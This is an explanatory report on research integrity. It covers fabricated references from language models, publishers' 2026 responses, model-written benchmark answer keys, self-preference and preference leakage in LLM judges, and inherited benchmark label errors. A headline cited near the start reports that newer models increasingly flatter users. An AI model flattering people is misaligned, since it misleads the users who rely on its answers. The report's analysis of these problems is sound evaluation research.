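Zhao and colleagues warn that future models will learn today's fabricated references, because models often train on the open collections the team audited. This is an inference, since they did not train a model on the affected papers or test whether existing models repeat particular fabricated titles. Researchers could test it by asking newer models for papers on a topic and looking for titles that exist only as citations, much as earlier prompts revealed "vegetative electron microscopy" in GPT-3.

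The latest evidence on models is more encouraging. Губайловский, in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, reports on a Stanford study that repeated tests of 50 known model behaviours on twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. The newest models almost never invented references. Tay, a university librarian in Singapore, found almost no fabrications among 100 references from specialised tools such as Consensus, Undermind and Elicit. These tools retrieve papers from an index and check each citation with ordinary code, not the language model.

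The audit's data end in 2025, so projecting its growth rate forward would ignore later changes in the models. But authors may keep using older models, and papers written with them take months to appear. Better models also don't remove the false entries already in databases. Tay found that the specialised tools inherit small errors from their index, and they could inherit a fabricated entry in the same way. Sakai and colleagues worry similarly about AI research agents that automatically fetch references from citation databases.

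### What servers, conferences and publishers did in 2026

In May, arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a language model's output. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, gave hallucinated references as an example in the announcement, which 404 Media quotes. Steinn Sigurðsson, arXiv's scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that the server uses a detection program and accepts complaints from readers. Banned authors can ask for reinstatement after the year, but some must then submit work that has already passed peer review, typically for their next three papers.

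Research-integrity experts welcomed the ban but doubted that arXiv could enforce it, according to Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026). The audit supports their doubts. arXiv was already receiving about 20,000 submissions a month in 2024, so a rise of 3.6 percentage points in lightly affected papers implies several hundred such papers a month.

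The ban could also punish someone who carelessly copied a fabricated reference, such as the "Distraction-based attack prompts" entry, from Google Scholar and never used a chatbot. Sakai and colleagues therefore argue that a fabricated reference does not prove AI use and should not bring an automatic penalty. They would rather give authors a checking tool before submission and let them correct mistakes. A ban is easier to defend when a paper has many fabricated references than when it has one that a database also lists.

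The volume of submissions makes any checking harder. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September, almost twice as many as two years earlier. On 1 October, the server introduced a stopgap limit for every submitter, which Avasthi (2026) describes as two submissions a month and three active at once. Avasthi, a scientist, objects that the pace of publication now depends on how much time volunteer moderators have rather than how much research people do. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that submissions still rose to 42,000 in October. A cap may slow the most prolific authors, but it does little about fabricated references spread across thousands of papers by different people.

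Journals and conferences have mostly responded by rejecting or retracting papers. ACM policy allows retraction over integrity problems caused by AI, and Denny and colleagues note that some computing-education venues now reject papers with fabricated references before review. The Science family of journals checks references automatically, and a spokesperson cited by 李 and 梅 said it had found no fabricated ones in its published papers. In May the Journal of Medical Ethics retracted a paper whose author had used AI to find sources without verifying them.

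Retraction Watch's *Publisher retracts editorial by education journal's editors for fake references* (2026) reports that Taylor & Francis retracted an opinion piece on academic freedom because it contained several fake references. The editors of the Journal of Further and Higher Education had written the piece and published it in their own journal in May, and they could not explain how the references got into it.

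Other publishers have been slower. In November 2025 a Springer Nature pharmacy journal published a paper citing a non-existent Nature article attributed to one of Retraction Watch's founders. The journal had still not corrected the paper a year later, according to Retraction Watch's *A year later, Springer Nature journal hasn’t updated article with fake reference* (2026). While such a paper is uncorrected, readers and databases can keep copying the false reference. Even a retraction may not remove the false entry if other papers cite the same non-existent article.

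People named in fabricated references have a reason to get them corrected but seldom know about them. The editor of Disability Studies Quarterly has written to alert scholars credited with papers they never wrote. Retraction Watch's *Above and beyond* (2026) recounts that one of them, Sarah Richardson, had seen invented citations in students' work but was surprised to hear of one involving her own.

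## Benchmarks whose answer keys were written by models

Some benchmark builders deliberately have a model write the answer key, often along with the questions. The Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) benchmark, released in March 2026, is a useful case because its builders expected the obvious objection to this practice and replied to it in detail.

### The ERI benchmark

Naser, Bani Awwad and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reasoning and Instruction (ERI) Benchmark*, divided engineering into 55 subdomains, such as steel design and orbital mechanics. They combined these with seven kinds of task and three levels of difficulty, which gave 1,155 combinations. For each combination, they asked GPT-5 Mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5, for five questions with answers, and they made this request ten times. This produced 57,750 questions, each with a reference answer from the same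 model.

A program then removed incomplete records, duplicate questions and entries of unusual length. Another OpenAI model, GPT-5.1, rated a random tenth of the remaining entries for quality. Naser and colleagues leave checks by human experts to future work.

They then gave more than 5,000 of the questions to seven models. Three LLM judges scored each reply from 1 to 5 against the reference answer. The judges were Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini and Mistral Small 3. GPT-5 came first with an average of 4.48, followed by Claude Sonnet 4 (4.31) and DeepSeek V3.1 (4.30). The other four models scored between 2.96 and 3.81.

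Naser and colleagues give four reasons why the lack of human-verified answers does little harm:

1. The benchmark compares models with one another. Errors in the reference answers affect all models equally, so they do not distort the ranking.
2. The models that wrote, answered and graded the questions share no training pipeline.
3. The three best models all scored at least 4.0 on 68.8% of the questions, which suggests that those reference answers are sound.
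4. The best models scored 3.0 or less on only 1.7% of the questions. A capable model should contradict a false reference answer and lose points for it, so no more than about 1.7% of the reference answers should be false.

### Wrong keys and rankings

Wrong keys can reverse a ranking, as they did for models X and Y in the first section. Whether they do so depends on how many there are and how often each model matches them. On a benchmark that marks each answer right or wrong, a model's score is

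score = (1 − *e*)*a* + *em*

Here *e* (earlier *w*) is the share of items with wrong keys, *a* is the model's accuracy on the sound items, and *m* (earlier *r*) is the rate at which it matches a wrong key. Suppose a tenth of the keys are wrong:

| | *a* | *m* | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stronger model | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.86 |
| Weaker model | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.9 × 0.90 + 0.1 × 0.60 = 0.87 |

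The weaker model wins by one point.

Wrong keys don't change the ranking if *m* is the same for every model. Each model then gains the same amount from them, so the stronger model still leads, though by 4.5 points instead of 5. An equal *m* is realistic for random slips, such as a typist entering "B" instead of "C", because no model is particularly likely to repeat them. It is less realistic for a model's mistakes, which models with similar training data tend to share.

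The order flips only if the gap in *m* is more than (1 − *e*)/*e* times the gap in *a*. If 10% of the keys are wrong, that factor is 9, so a gap of more than 45 points in *m* reverses a 5-point lead in accuracy. If 2% are wrong, the factor is 49, and no possible gap in *m* could reverse that lead. A small share of wrong keys can therefore change the order only of models with nearly equal accuracy.

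ERI scores replies from 1 to 5, so two models can differ by at most 4 points on any question. If 1.7% of the reference answers were false, they could change the gap between two models by at most about 0.07 points. That is too little to erase GPT-5's lead of 0.17, but enough to reverse the order of Mistral 7B (3.81) and Llama 3.3 70B (3.75). If 8.5% were false, however, and GPT-5 scored two points higher than Claude Sonnet 4 on those questions because it repeated the errors, that would account for GPT-5's whole lead. The claim about rankings therefore depends on the 1.7% figure.

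### Agreement among models

A question with a false reference answer falls in the 1.7% only if the best models answer it correctly and the judges mark them down for contradicting the reference. If the best models make the same mistake as the reference, they score highly, and the question falls in the 68.8% that supposedly have sound answers.

Naser and colleagues warn that some questions may refer to engineering standards that have since changed. If GPT-5 Mini gives a safety limit from an old edition of a building code, other models may give the same limit because they were trained on far more pages about the old edition than the new one, and the judges would not flag the error. Models can agree because they are right or because they learned the same mistake, and their scores look the same in both cases.

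The judges could also miss an error in a reference answer. ERI's reference answers are often explanations, so a reply that follows the same method but reaches a different, correct number might still earn a 4. But some of the 1.7% are probably sound questions that were hard for the best models. The figure could therefore be too low as well as too high, so it is not an upper bound.

Naser and colleagues add that smaller models outscored the best ones on fewer than 0.1% of questions. They would expect smaller models to score higher on a question if they repeated a false reference answer that the best models corrected. However, the model most likely to share GPT-5 Mini's errors is GPT-5, which is one of the best models. It would be more informative to look for questions on which GPT-5 matches the reference while Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek V3.1 both give the same different answer.

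Having engineers check a random sample of the reference answers would put an upper bound on the share that are false. If they checked 300 answers and found no errors, that share would very likely be below 1%, since the upper limit at 95% confidence is about 3/*n* when *n* random items show no errors. Engineers make mistakes too, but they can look up the current edition of the code.

### Do models favour their relatives?

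The claim that ERI's models share no training pipeline is hard to accept, because OpenAI made the model that wrote the reference answers, the model that rated a sample of them, the top-ranked model (GPT-5) and one of the three judges (GPT-4.1 Mini). GPT-5 may be the best of the seven models tested, and the ranking was the same under each judge, which is evidence against favouritism by GPT-4.1 Mini. But all three judges used the same reference answers, so their agreement does not rule out the possibility that those answers favoured GPT-5.

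Several experiments have measured how strongly model judges favour their own output. *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) reports that models rated their own texts above texts that people considered equally good. Models that were better at recognising their own writing favoured it more. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) objects that many such studies drew the judges and the models being judged from the same pool. Each judge was therefore compared with a different set of models, which makes the cause of the bias hard to identify.

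Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, found a larger problem. A judge that got a question wrong may choose its own bad answer only because it cannot tell which answer is better. To correct for this, they replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor one from another model and measured how often the judge chose the replacement. If the judge chose its own answer more often than the replacement, they treated the difference as a preference for its own work. After they applied this correction to four earlier sets of experiments, about half of the results lost statistical significance.

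The correction also changes which models look biased. These are the results for six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 on AlpacaEval, a collection of open-ended requests:

| Parameters | Preference for its own worse answer | Remaining after the correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| 1.5 billion | 48.7% | −0.4 points |
| 3 billion | 41.4% | −2.3 points |
| 7 billion | 37.6% | 4.9 points |
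| 14 billion | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| 32 billion | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

Before the correction, the smallest model seems the most biased. Afterwards, only the three largest show any bias, and it grows with size. The result comes from one model family on one benchmark, and three other LLMs decided which answers were worse. If the pattern is general, though, the large models that benchmark builders tend to choose as judges would be the most biased.

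A judge can also favour models trained on its output, a bias that Li, Sun and colleagues call preference leakage in their 2025 paper of the same name. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer the same 30,000 prompts, then trained copies of two smaller models on each set of answers. The three original models then judged the trained models against each other.

The preference leakage score compares the win rate a student gets from its own teacher with the average of the win rates it gets from both teachers. If GPT-4o gives its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gives the same student 40%, the average is 50%, and GPT-4o's rate is 20% higher than that average. The score averages this excess over both students.

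The scores ranged from 13.1% to 37.1% when Gemini was one of the two teachers, but were close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, perhaps because those two have similar tastes. For GPT-4o and Gemini, the bias depended on how closely the judge was related to the model that wrote the training data:

| Relation of the judge to the model that wrote the training data | Average score |
|---|---|
| Same model | 23.6% |
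| The writer had itself trained on the judge's output | 19.3% to 22.3% |
| Same company, same series | 8.9% |
| Same company, different series | 2.8% |

The judges were no better than chance at recognising their students' answers, so recognition does not explain this bias. Style explains part of it. In a later test, rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the score for GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%. The bias was smallest on mathematics and other questions with definite answers.

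Favouritism by the judges is probably a minor problem for ERI, because GPT-4.1 Mini and GPT-5 Mini belong to different series and GPT-4.1 Mini was only one of three judges. None of these experiments measured how much a model gains when a related model writes the answer key, which is the larger uncertainty. Researchers could test this by having an OpenAI model and an Anthropic model write reference answers to the same questions, then comparing the model rankings that each set of answers produces.

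Judges also seem to grade model-written work more accurately than human work. For *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 224 high-school students' answers to 14 mathematics problems and had models write 224 more. Gemini 3 Pro exactly matched an expert's mark on 67.6% of the model-written answers but on only 37.7% of the students' answers. A second human grader matched the first on 82% of a sample of the students' answers.

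The students wrote by hand, so transcription errors might explain some of the gap, though the researchers corrected the transcripts. A developer who tests an LLM judge only on model-written answers could still overestimate how well it grades answers written by people.

### Labels in hallucination-detection benchmarks

To test a program meant to detect hallucinations in a model's answers, researchers need labels showing which answers are false. They usually produce these labels automatically, by comparing each answer with a short reference.

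Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, argue that such labels often measure the wrong thing. An answer is *faithful* to the reference if the reference supports every claim in it. It is *factually correct* if nothing in it contradicts the reference and none of its specific claims is false. Suppose the question asks for the capital of Australia and the reference is "Canberra":

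| Answer | Faithful to the reference | Factually correct |
|---|---|---|
| "Canberra" | Yes | Yes |
| "Canberra, where parliament has met since 1927" | No | Yes |
| "Canberra, the country's largest city" | No | No |
| "Sydney" | No | No |

A label based on faithfulness counts the answer about parliament as a hallucination, although it is true.

In the study, published in October 2026, one person labelled 900 answers from three small models for factual correctness. A second person labelled 300 of them, and the two agreed well, at 0.81 after correction for chance. Seven LLM judges then labelled the same answers under different instructions. The table shows the agreement of four of them with the human labels, as a range over the three models that wrote the answers:

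| Judge | Told to check faithfulness | Told to check factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.02 to 0.31 | 0.62 to 0.78 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.19 to 0.53 | 0.63 to 0.77 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.69 to 0.74 | 0.71 to 0.76 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.23 to 0.37 | 0.22 to 0.47 |

GPT-5.4 applied the faithfulness instruction most literally. It labelled 144 of Mistral-7B's 147 correct answers as hallucinations, compared with 40 under the other instruction. When Valjakka and colleagues deleted the extra details from a set of answers, the rate of these false alarms under the faithfulness instruction fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

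Mistral-7B wrote 300 of the answers, so in this extreme case almost half of the labels were wrong. The errors would also affect some detectors more than others. A crude detector that flags every long answer would match many of the wrong labels, while one that recognises true details would lose points for doing so. This could change the ranking of published detectors, but Valjakka and colleagues did not test whether it does.

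Labels that measure faithfulness are right for some tasks, such as summarising a document, but not for a benchmark that claims to measure truth. Valjakka and colleagues recommend that benchmark builders state which criterion they mean and check their automatic labels against a small set of human ones. Their human labels come mostly from one person and cover short questions in English, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere.

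### Icelandic tests

Many benchmarks in smaller languages are machine-translated, and the people who publish them may not speak the language. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (Ingimundarson, Friðriksdóttir and colleagues, 2026) examined samples from twelve Icelandic benchmarks. Three of the researchers, all trained in Icelandic linguistics, rated each item as sound, flawed or severely flawed.

| Benchmark | How its makers produced it | Items rated | Result |
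|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag (completing a passage) | Machine translation | 250 | None sound |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | Machine translation | 28 | Under 10% sound |
| ARC (school science), EuroEval version | Machine translation | 112 | 20% sound |
| ARC, Miðeind version | Machine translation with Icelandic names | 112 | 55% sound |
| MultiWikiQA (questions on Wikipedia articles) | Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote it | 250 | Under half sound |
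| IcelandicQA (questions on Wikipedia articles) | GPT-4o wrote it, then people corrected it | 200 | Much better than MultiWikiQA, with some errors |
| WinoGrande (common-sense reasoning) | People translated and adapted it | 109 | No severely flawed items |

EuroEval and Miðeind each run a public leaderboard for Icelandic. Claude 3.5 Sonnet translated both leaderboards' versions of ARC, so the difference between 20% and 55% probably comes from the instructions or later processing. EuroEval treats its versions of ARC, MMLU and HellaSwag as unofficial and leaves them out of its published results, though anyone can run them. Miðeind's version of ARC counts towards its leaderboard.

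A flawed item can still have a correct key. The raters classed 37% of the items in EuroEval's ARC as severely flawed, but a model might still be able to answer some of them despite the poor Icelandic. Other items are unusable. One question consists of the Icelandic word for "gases" repeated 399 times. In Miðeind's version, a question about Louis Pasteur's process for treating milk refers to "Louis Guðmundsson".

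Human involvement did not guarantee quality. Belebele's developers say they used only human translators for the reading test, yet in one Icelandic item the correct answer, the country Turkey, appears as *kalkúnn*, the bird. Ingimundarson and colleagues suspect that the translators used machine translation.

The raters knew which tests were machine-generated, which may have influenced their ratings. They often disagreed about the three worst tests in the table, with agreement between 0.22 and 0.39, although none of them rated any HellaSwag item as sound. The study did not measure how the flaws affect model rankings.

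### The case for machine-written tests

The main argument for letting models write tests is that it saves labor. If an engineer needed 20 minutes to write and answer each ERI question, all 57,750 would take 19,250 hours, or about ten years of full-time work. *A Survey on Evaluating Quality and Trustworthiness in LLM-Generated Data* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) argues that synthetic data also help where real data are running out. But it warns that many researchers use models to score or filter the data, which adds those models' biases.

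Model-written benchmarks can also cover more topics and languages. GPQA Diamond, a widely used science benchmark, has 198 questions, too few to show whether a model is weaker on corrosion than on fluid mechanics. ERI started with 50 questions for every combination of subdomain, task and difficulty. MultiWikiQA covers 306 languages and may be the only reading test for models in some of them.

A third advantage is that the questions can be replaced quickly. Once a benchmark is public, later models may train on its questions and memorise the answers, but a builder can have a model write new questions within hours. The knowledge behind them is still only as recent as the writing model's training data, so a new edition of ERI from the same model could repeat the same outdated standards.

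Machine-written keys can also be accurate. For *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science*, Schroeder, Ambarwati and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write questions and answers that follow American teaching standards. Three other models checked them, and the researchers dropped any question on which the checkers disagreed. Ambarwati, who taught science for ten years, then reviewed 240 of the remaining 2,228 items. She found no wrong answers and only four questions that did not fit their standard. If the sample is representative, the share of wrong keys is very likely below about 1.3%. School science is much easier than professional engineering, so this result doesn't show that ERI's key is accurate, but one teacher's review provided the kind of evidence that ERI lacks.

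A good test needs more than a correct answer key. Most of the nine models that Schroeder and colleagues tested scored above 90%, and on many questions at least 95% of the answers were right, so those questions barely distinguish the models. None of the reviewed questions included diagrams or required interpreting data, although the standards require both skills.

The checking process may also have helped OpenAI's open model OSS 120b, which was one of the three checkers and came first with 98%. Dropping disputed questions would have removed some on which its answers differed from the key. The effect was probably small, since the researchers dropped only 89 questions, about 4%, and Google's Gemma 4 31b also scored 98% though it was not a checker.

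Checking an answer usually takes less time than writing a question, so builders can have people check model-written items and still save much of the time. IcelandicQA was built this way, and reviewers later did something similar for MALLS, a set of logic translations written by GPT-4. It is best to check items before publication, because other builders may copy them, errors included, into new benchmarks.

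## Label errors copied from one benchmark to the next

Benchmark builders often start from an older benchmark, because writing and checking thousands of new questions is expensive. They usually copy its answer key too, including any mistakes. One question in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, is how many apples two neighbours eat in 30 days if each eats 4 a day. The answer is 240, but the key gives 150, because its worked solution has one neighbour eating one apple a day. GSM-MC, a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, keeps 150 as the correct answer and omits 240 from the options, so no model can answer the question correctly.

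In *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory*, Land and Bikel (2026) used the answers of 114 models to search for label errors in seven benchmarks with 20,986 items in total. They argue that maintainers rarely revisit labels after a benchmark comes out, and that later builders treat those labels as settled.

### How copying spreads errors and adds new ones

A calculus problem in SciBench asks how far a hawk's dropped prey travels along a curved path before it hits the ground. SciBench gives the correct answer, 209.1 metres. MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options per question instead of four, reused the problem and used a language model to write the incorrect options. During this conversion the answer key changed to 198.7 metres, although 209.1 was still among the options. JudgeBench, a test for LLM judges, then used MMLU-Pro's key to decide which of two chatbot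 answers was better. The answers were 198.7 and 202.7, so both were wrong, but a judge scores a point only for choosing 198.7.

Copying can also spoil a sound question. One MMLU question is how viruses most commonly kill cells, and the keyed answer is apoptosis, in which the cell destroys itself. For MMLU-Pro, GPT-4 Turbo added the option that the cell bursts, which textbooks cite about as often as apoptosis. The keyed answer is still apoptosis, but the question now has two defensible answers.

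Benchmarks can also copy flaws other than wrong labels. HaluBench, a test for hallucination detectors, takes 10,000 of its 14,900 items word for word from an older test, HaluEval QA, in which the false answers average 11.2 words and the true ones 2.3. In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) trained a simple classifier on six features of the answers, such as their length and number of negations, without using the questions. On the copied items, it scored 0.971 at separating true from false answers, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A detector could therefore do well on most of HaluBench by counting the words in each answer.

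Image benchmarks also inherit label errors. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled the 50,000 ImageNet images that researchers usually test models on, and found about 12% of the original labels wrong. Some later benchmarks reuse these images and labels, so they inherit the errors. Others apply ImageNet's list of 1,000 categories to new images. In six of these, Volkov and colleagues estimate error rates 1.7 to 5.8 times ImageNet's, based on how often the label contradicts an answer that two models agree on. This assumes that the two models are as reliable on the new images as on the old ones. The highest ratio is for ImageNet-A, whose makers deliberately chose difficult images, so the models may just have agreed on wrong answers more often there.

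### Earlier audits

Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021), in *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, examined ten popular test sets of images, text and audio. An algorithm flagged suspicious labels and crowd workers checked them, confirming 51% of the flags on average. They estimated that at least 3.3% of labels were wrong on average across the ten test sets, and about 6% in ImageNet. The ImageNet estimate is half of what Volkov and colleagues found, partly because the crowd workers saw only labels the algorithm had flagged.

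Gema and colleagues published MMLU-Redux, a re-annotation of MMLU, in 2025. *What Does MMLU Actually Measure?* (2026) matched MMLU-Redux to 5,984 MMLU questions and found that 374 of them (6.25%) were flagged.

One round of correction may not fix every error in a benchmark. In 2017, a team combined five older tests into a collection that researchers use to test whether models can tell apart the meanings of a word. Another team corrected the collection in 2022. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) changed another 211 labels in the corrected version and removed 56 items that had no valid answer.

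Correcting a benchmark's answer key does not always change the ranking of models. Northcutt and colleagues found no change in their experiments, though they calculated that a modest rise in the share of mislabelled images would have put a small model ahead of a larger one. *From Small to Large* (2026) reports that removing 125 medical questions with doubtful keys raised the scores of all twelve models by two to three points, but changed the ranking only by separating two models that had been tied. GSM8K is an exception. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (Truong, Tu and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 5% of its questions are invalid, and that a revision moved DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest place to second. Most good models get nearly all of GSM8K right, so a few bad questions can change their order.

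### Three sources of error

Four of the seven benchmarks that Land and Bikel audited are preference benchmarks: RewardBench, RewardBench 2, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Each item has a prompt and two or more chatbot answers, one of which is labeled the best. Developers use these benchmarks to compare LLM judges and reward models, which score answers so that another model can learn from the scores. The other three, GSM-MC, MATH-MC and GPQA Diamond, are ordinary multiple-choice tests.

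Land and Bikel read the suspicious items and found that most errors came from the rules and automatic checks that benchmark builders had used to assign labels. RM-Bench pairs short correct answers with longer ones that contain a planted error, to test whether reward models score style above substance. Some of the short answers are useless. When the prompt requests a program that finds the common elements of two arrays, the answer labeled better restates the task in one sentence, while the answer labeled worse gives working code. In RewardBench, a function that should round to the nearest whole number always rounds down, but it is labeled correct because the automatic tests never covered the case in which it fails.

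Older LLM judges made some of these mistakes. GPT-4 gave a high score to a long answer about Japanese business etiquette that claimed women are expected to lead meetings. It gave a lower score to a shorter, accurate answer, and RewardBench's label follows those scores.

Other errors, such as those about the apples and the hawk, came from source benchmarks. The rest of the flagged items have no single best answer. In one GSM8K problem, a carriage ride costs $15 for the first paid hour, and each later hour is "twice the cost". Three paid hours cost $75 if both later hours are $30, or $105 if the price doubles every hour. In MATH-MC, every item Land and Bikel examined has two options that express the same answer in different notation, and the key accepts only one.

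### How the method works

Psychologists developed item response theory to estimate the ability of test takers and the quality of test questions at the same time. Land and Bikel treat each model as a test taker. On a sound item, a stronger model should be more likely to choose the reference answer, which here means the answer in the key. The four-parameter version of the theory gives the probability that it does so:

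P = *c* + (*d* − *c*) · σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

- θ is the model's ability, on a scale where the average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1.
- *b* is the item's difficulty, the ability at which P is halfway between *c* and *d*.
- *a* is its discrimination, or how sharply P changes around that point.
- *c* is the floor, the probability for a very weak model. With two options and random guessing, it is 0.5.
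- *d* is the ceiling, the probability for an extremely strong model.

For an item with *a* = 2, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1, a weak model (θ = −1) chooses the reference answer 56% of the time, an average model 75% and a strong one (θ = 1) 94%. If *d* is 0, the same three models choose it 44%, 25% and 6% of the time, so the curve falls as ability rises. A wrong key should produce this pattern, because stronger models choose the true answer more often.

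Land and Bikel estimate these numbers by looking for the values that make the observed answers most probable. They first estimate the abilities from 16,300 items on which better models tended to do better. They then hold the abilities fixed and fit *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* for each item separately.

The ceiling *d* is a poor basis for ranking items to flag. Of the 19,164 items in the fit, 12,357 have a *d* above 0.999, so it barely distinguishes them. The fitting program can also converge to a poor solution, and it gave one clearly wrong item a *d* of 0.73.

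Land and Bikel therefore fit each item twice more, once with the ceiling forced to 1 and once with it forced to 0, and compare the results:

Δℓ = ℓ(*d* = 0) − ℓ(*d* = 1)

Here ℓ measures how well a curve fits. It is the logarithm of the probability that the curve assigns to each model's result, averaged over the models, and values closer to zero are better. Since *a* is always positive, the curve with *d* = 1 rises with ability and the curve with *d* = 0 falls. If Δℓ is positive, the falling curve fits better and the item is flagged.

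Suppose ten weak models (θ = −1) and ten strong ones (θ = 1) answer two items with two options each. On the sound item, 4 weak and 9 strong models choose the reference answer. A rising curve can match this exactly, with probabilities of 40% and 90%, so

ℓ(*d* = 1) = (4 ln 0.4 + 6 ln 0.6 + 9 ln 0.9 + 1 ln 0.1) / 20 = −0.499

A falling curve cannot follow the rise. The best it can do is stay flat at the overall rate of 13 in 20, or 65%:

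ℓ(*d* = 0) = (13 ln 0.65 + 7 ln 0.35) / 20 = −0.647

The same calculation for an item with a wrong key, on which 5 weak models but only 1 strong model choose the reference answer, gives the opposite result:

| | Weak models matching the key | Strong models matching the key | Best rising curve | Best falling curve | Δℓ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound item | 4 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 40% to 90%, ℓ = −0.499 | Flat at 65%, ℓ = −0.647 | −0.148 |
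| Wrong key | 5 of 10 | 1 of 10 | Flat at 30%, ℓ = −0.611 | 50% to 10%, ℓ = −0.509 | +0.102 |

The method flags only the second item. A hard but sound item does not show this pattern, because the strongest models should miss it least, even if most models miss it.

### Results

The comparison flagged 874 items. To check them, Land and Bikel had GPT-5.4 label each item's key as correct, wrong or subjective (more than one answer is acceptable). By these labels, 81% of the flagged items had wrong or subjective keys, compared with 3% of the others. Among the 200 most suspicious items, 95% had wrong keys, not counting subjective ones.

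| Method of ranking items | Wrong keys in the top 200 | Wrong or subjective in the top 874 |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-ceiling comparison | 95.0% | 81.0% |
| How many of the ten strongest models reject the key | 91.5% | 78.6% |
| Classifier trained on *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* | 90.0% | 74.0% |
| Low ceiling *d* | 87.0% | 73.8% |
| How many of all the models reject the key | 73.5% | 66.2% |

Counting how many of the ten strongest models disagree with the answer key works almost as well as the full method, finding 183 wrong keys in the top 200 instead of 190. Most of the useful information therefore comes from those models' disagreements. The full method also needs many models. Its precision in the top 100 was 98% with all 114 models, 97% with 57, 85% with 15, and 71% with 7. The simple count reached 75% with 7 models.

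By GPT-5.4's labels, the method missed roughly four in ten flawed items. About 710 of the flagged items were flawed, as were 3% of the 18,290 unflagged items, or about 550. Other screens also miss many errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested several signals on 373 MMLU questions, nine of which experts had marked as flawed, and the signals found between two and four of the nine.

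Preference benchmarks account for 842 of the 874 flags, and RM-Bench alone for 596. RM-Bench repeats each prompt with answers in several styles, so one original mistake can produce many flagged items. Only about 0.5% of the items in the three multiple-choice tests were flagged, so factual answer keys appear to be much more accurate than labels that mark which chatbot answer is better.

### A reward model that agrees with wrong keys

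Knowing the right answer does not explain why a model would match a wrong key, so Land and Bikel compared how often each reward model agreed with the flagged labels. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the flagged labels on preference items, while its peers agreed with 38%. If 5% of a benchmark's keys are wrong, a 40-point difference adds two points to a model's score, according to the previous section's scoring formula for wrong keys.

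Land and Bikel offer two explanations. One is accidental contamination, where test items ended up in the training data. Skywork trained the model on 40 million preference pairs from public datasets, and the benchmarks draw on some of the same sources. The other is over-optimisation, where developers choose training data and model versions for their effect on a particular benchmark score, and the model learns that benchmark's labelling patterns. The models' answers fit both explanations equally well. Skywork published the training data for an earlier generation of its reward models but not for this one, so outsiders cannot search this model's data for the flagged items.

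A model can also learn wrong labels without seeing the test or being chosen for its score on it. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image models reproduced ImageNet's wrong test labels more often than smaller ones, presumably because the training labels contain the same systematic errors. Agreement with wrong test labels is therefore a reason to investigate a model, but it doesn't prove that the developer did anything wrong.

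*ConStat* (2024) defines contamination as any inflated benchmark score that doesn't carry over to real performance on the task, whatever the cause, so both explanations would count. That definition is sensible for someone choosing a reward model, but a developer who wants to fix the problem needs to know the cause.

Rewording the items might help to show why Skywork's model agrees with the wrong keys. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) compared 47 public models on original and paraphrased questions and concluded that contamination mostly raised their scores by similar amounts. If Skywork's model stops agreeing with the wrong keys when the items are paraphrased, it probably memorised the originals. If it still agrees, it more likely learned a general habit, such as preferring the kind of answer that the benchmark's rules reward.

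### How reliable is the 95% figure?

The 95% measures agreement with GPT-5.4, which did not use independent evidence. For each item, it read up to three arguments from strong models for the reference answer and up to three for the main alternative, then decided between the two answers. The method flags an item when strong models reject its reference answer, so both the flagging and the check relied on strong models' judgments.

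GPT-5.4 was also one of the 114 models. When Land and Bikel repeated the analysis without it, the ranking was almost exactly the same. This shows that the result did not depend on GPT-5.4's own answers, but as they acknowledge, it does not rule out a bias that all the models share.

Land and Bikel also read every item with a Δℓ above 0.05, except those in GPQA Diamond. They report that GPT-5.4 identified many errors accurately but sometimes accepted a key that they would have called subjective. On one item that asked for ten palindromes, it apparently relied on other models' incorrect counts and wrongly judged the key correct. A precision figure based on Land and Bikel's own verdicts would have been more convincing than the 95%, but they do not give one.

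Relying on a single model to check labels is a particular concern for preference items. In *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro found 191 errors in a test set of human preferences between chatbot answers. When Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.8 judged the same pairs, at least two of the three models agreed on only 118 of the errors, and all three agreed on only 38. The errors at the top of Land and Bikel's list are probably clearer than these, since many involve broken code or plainly false claims.

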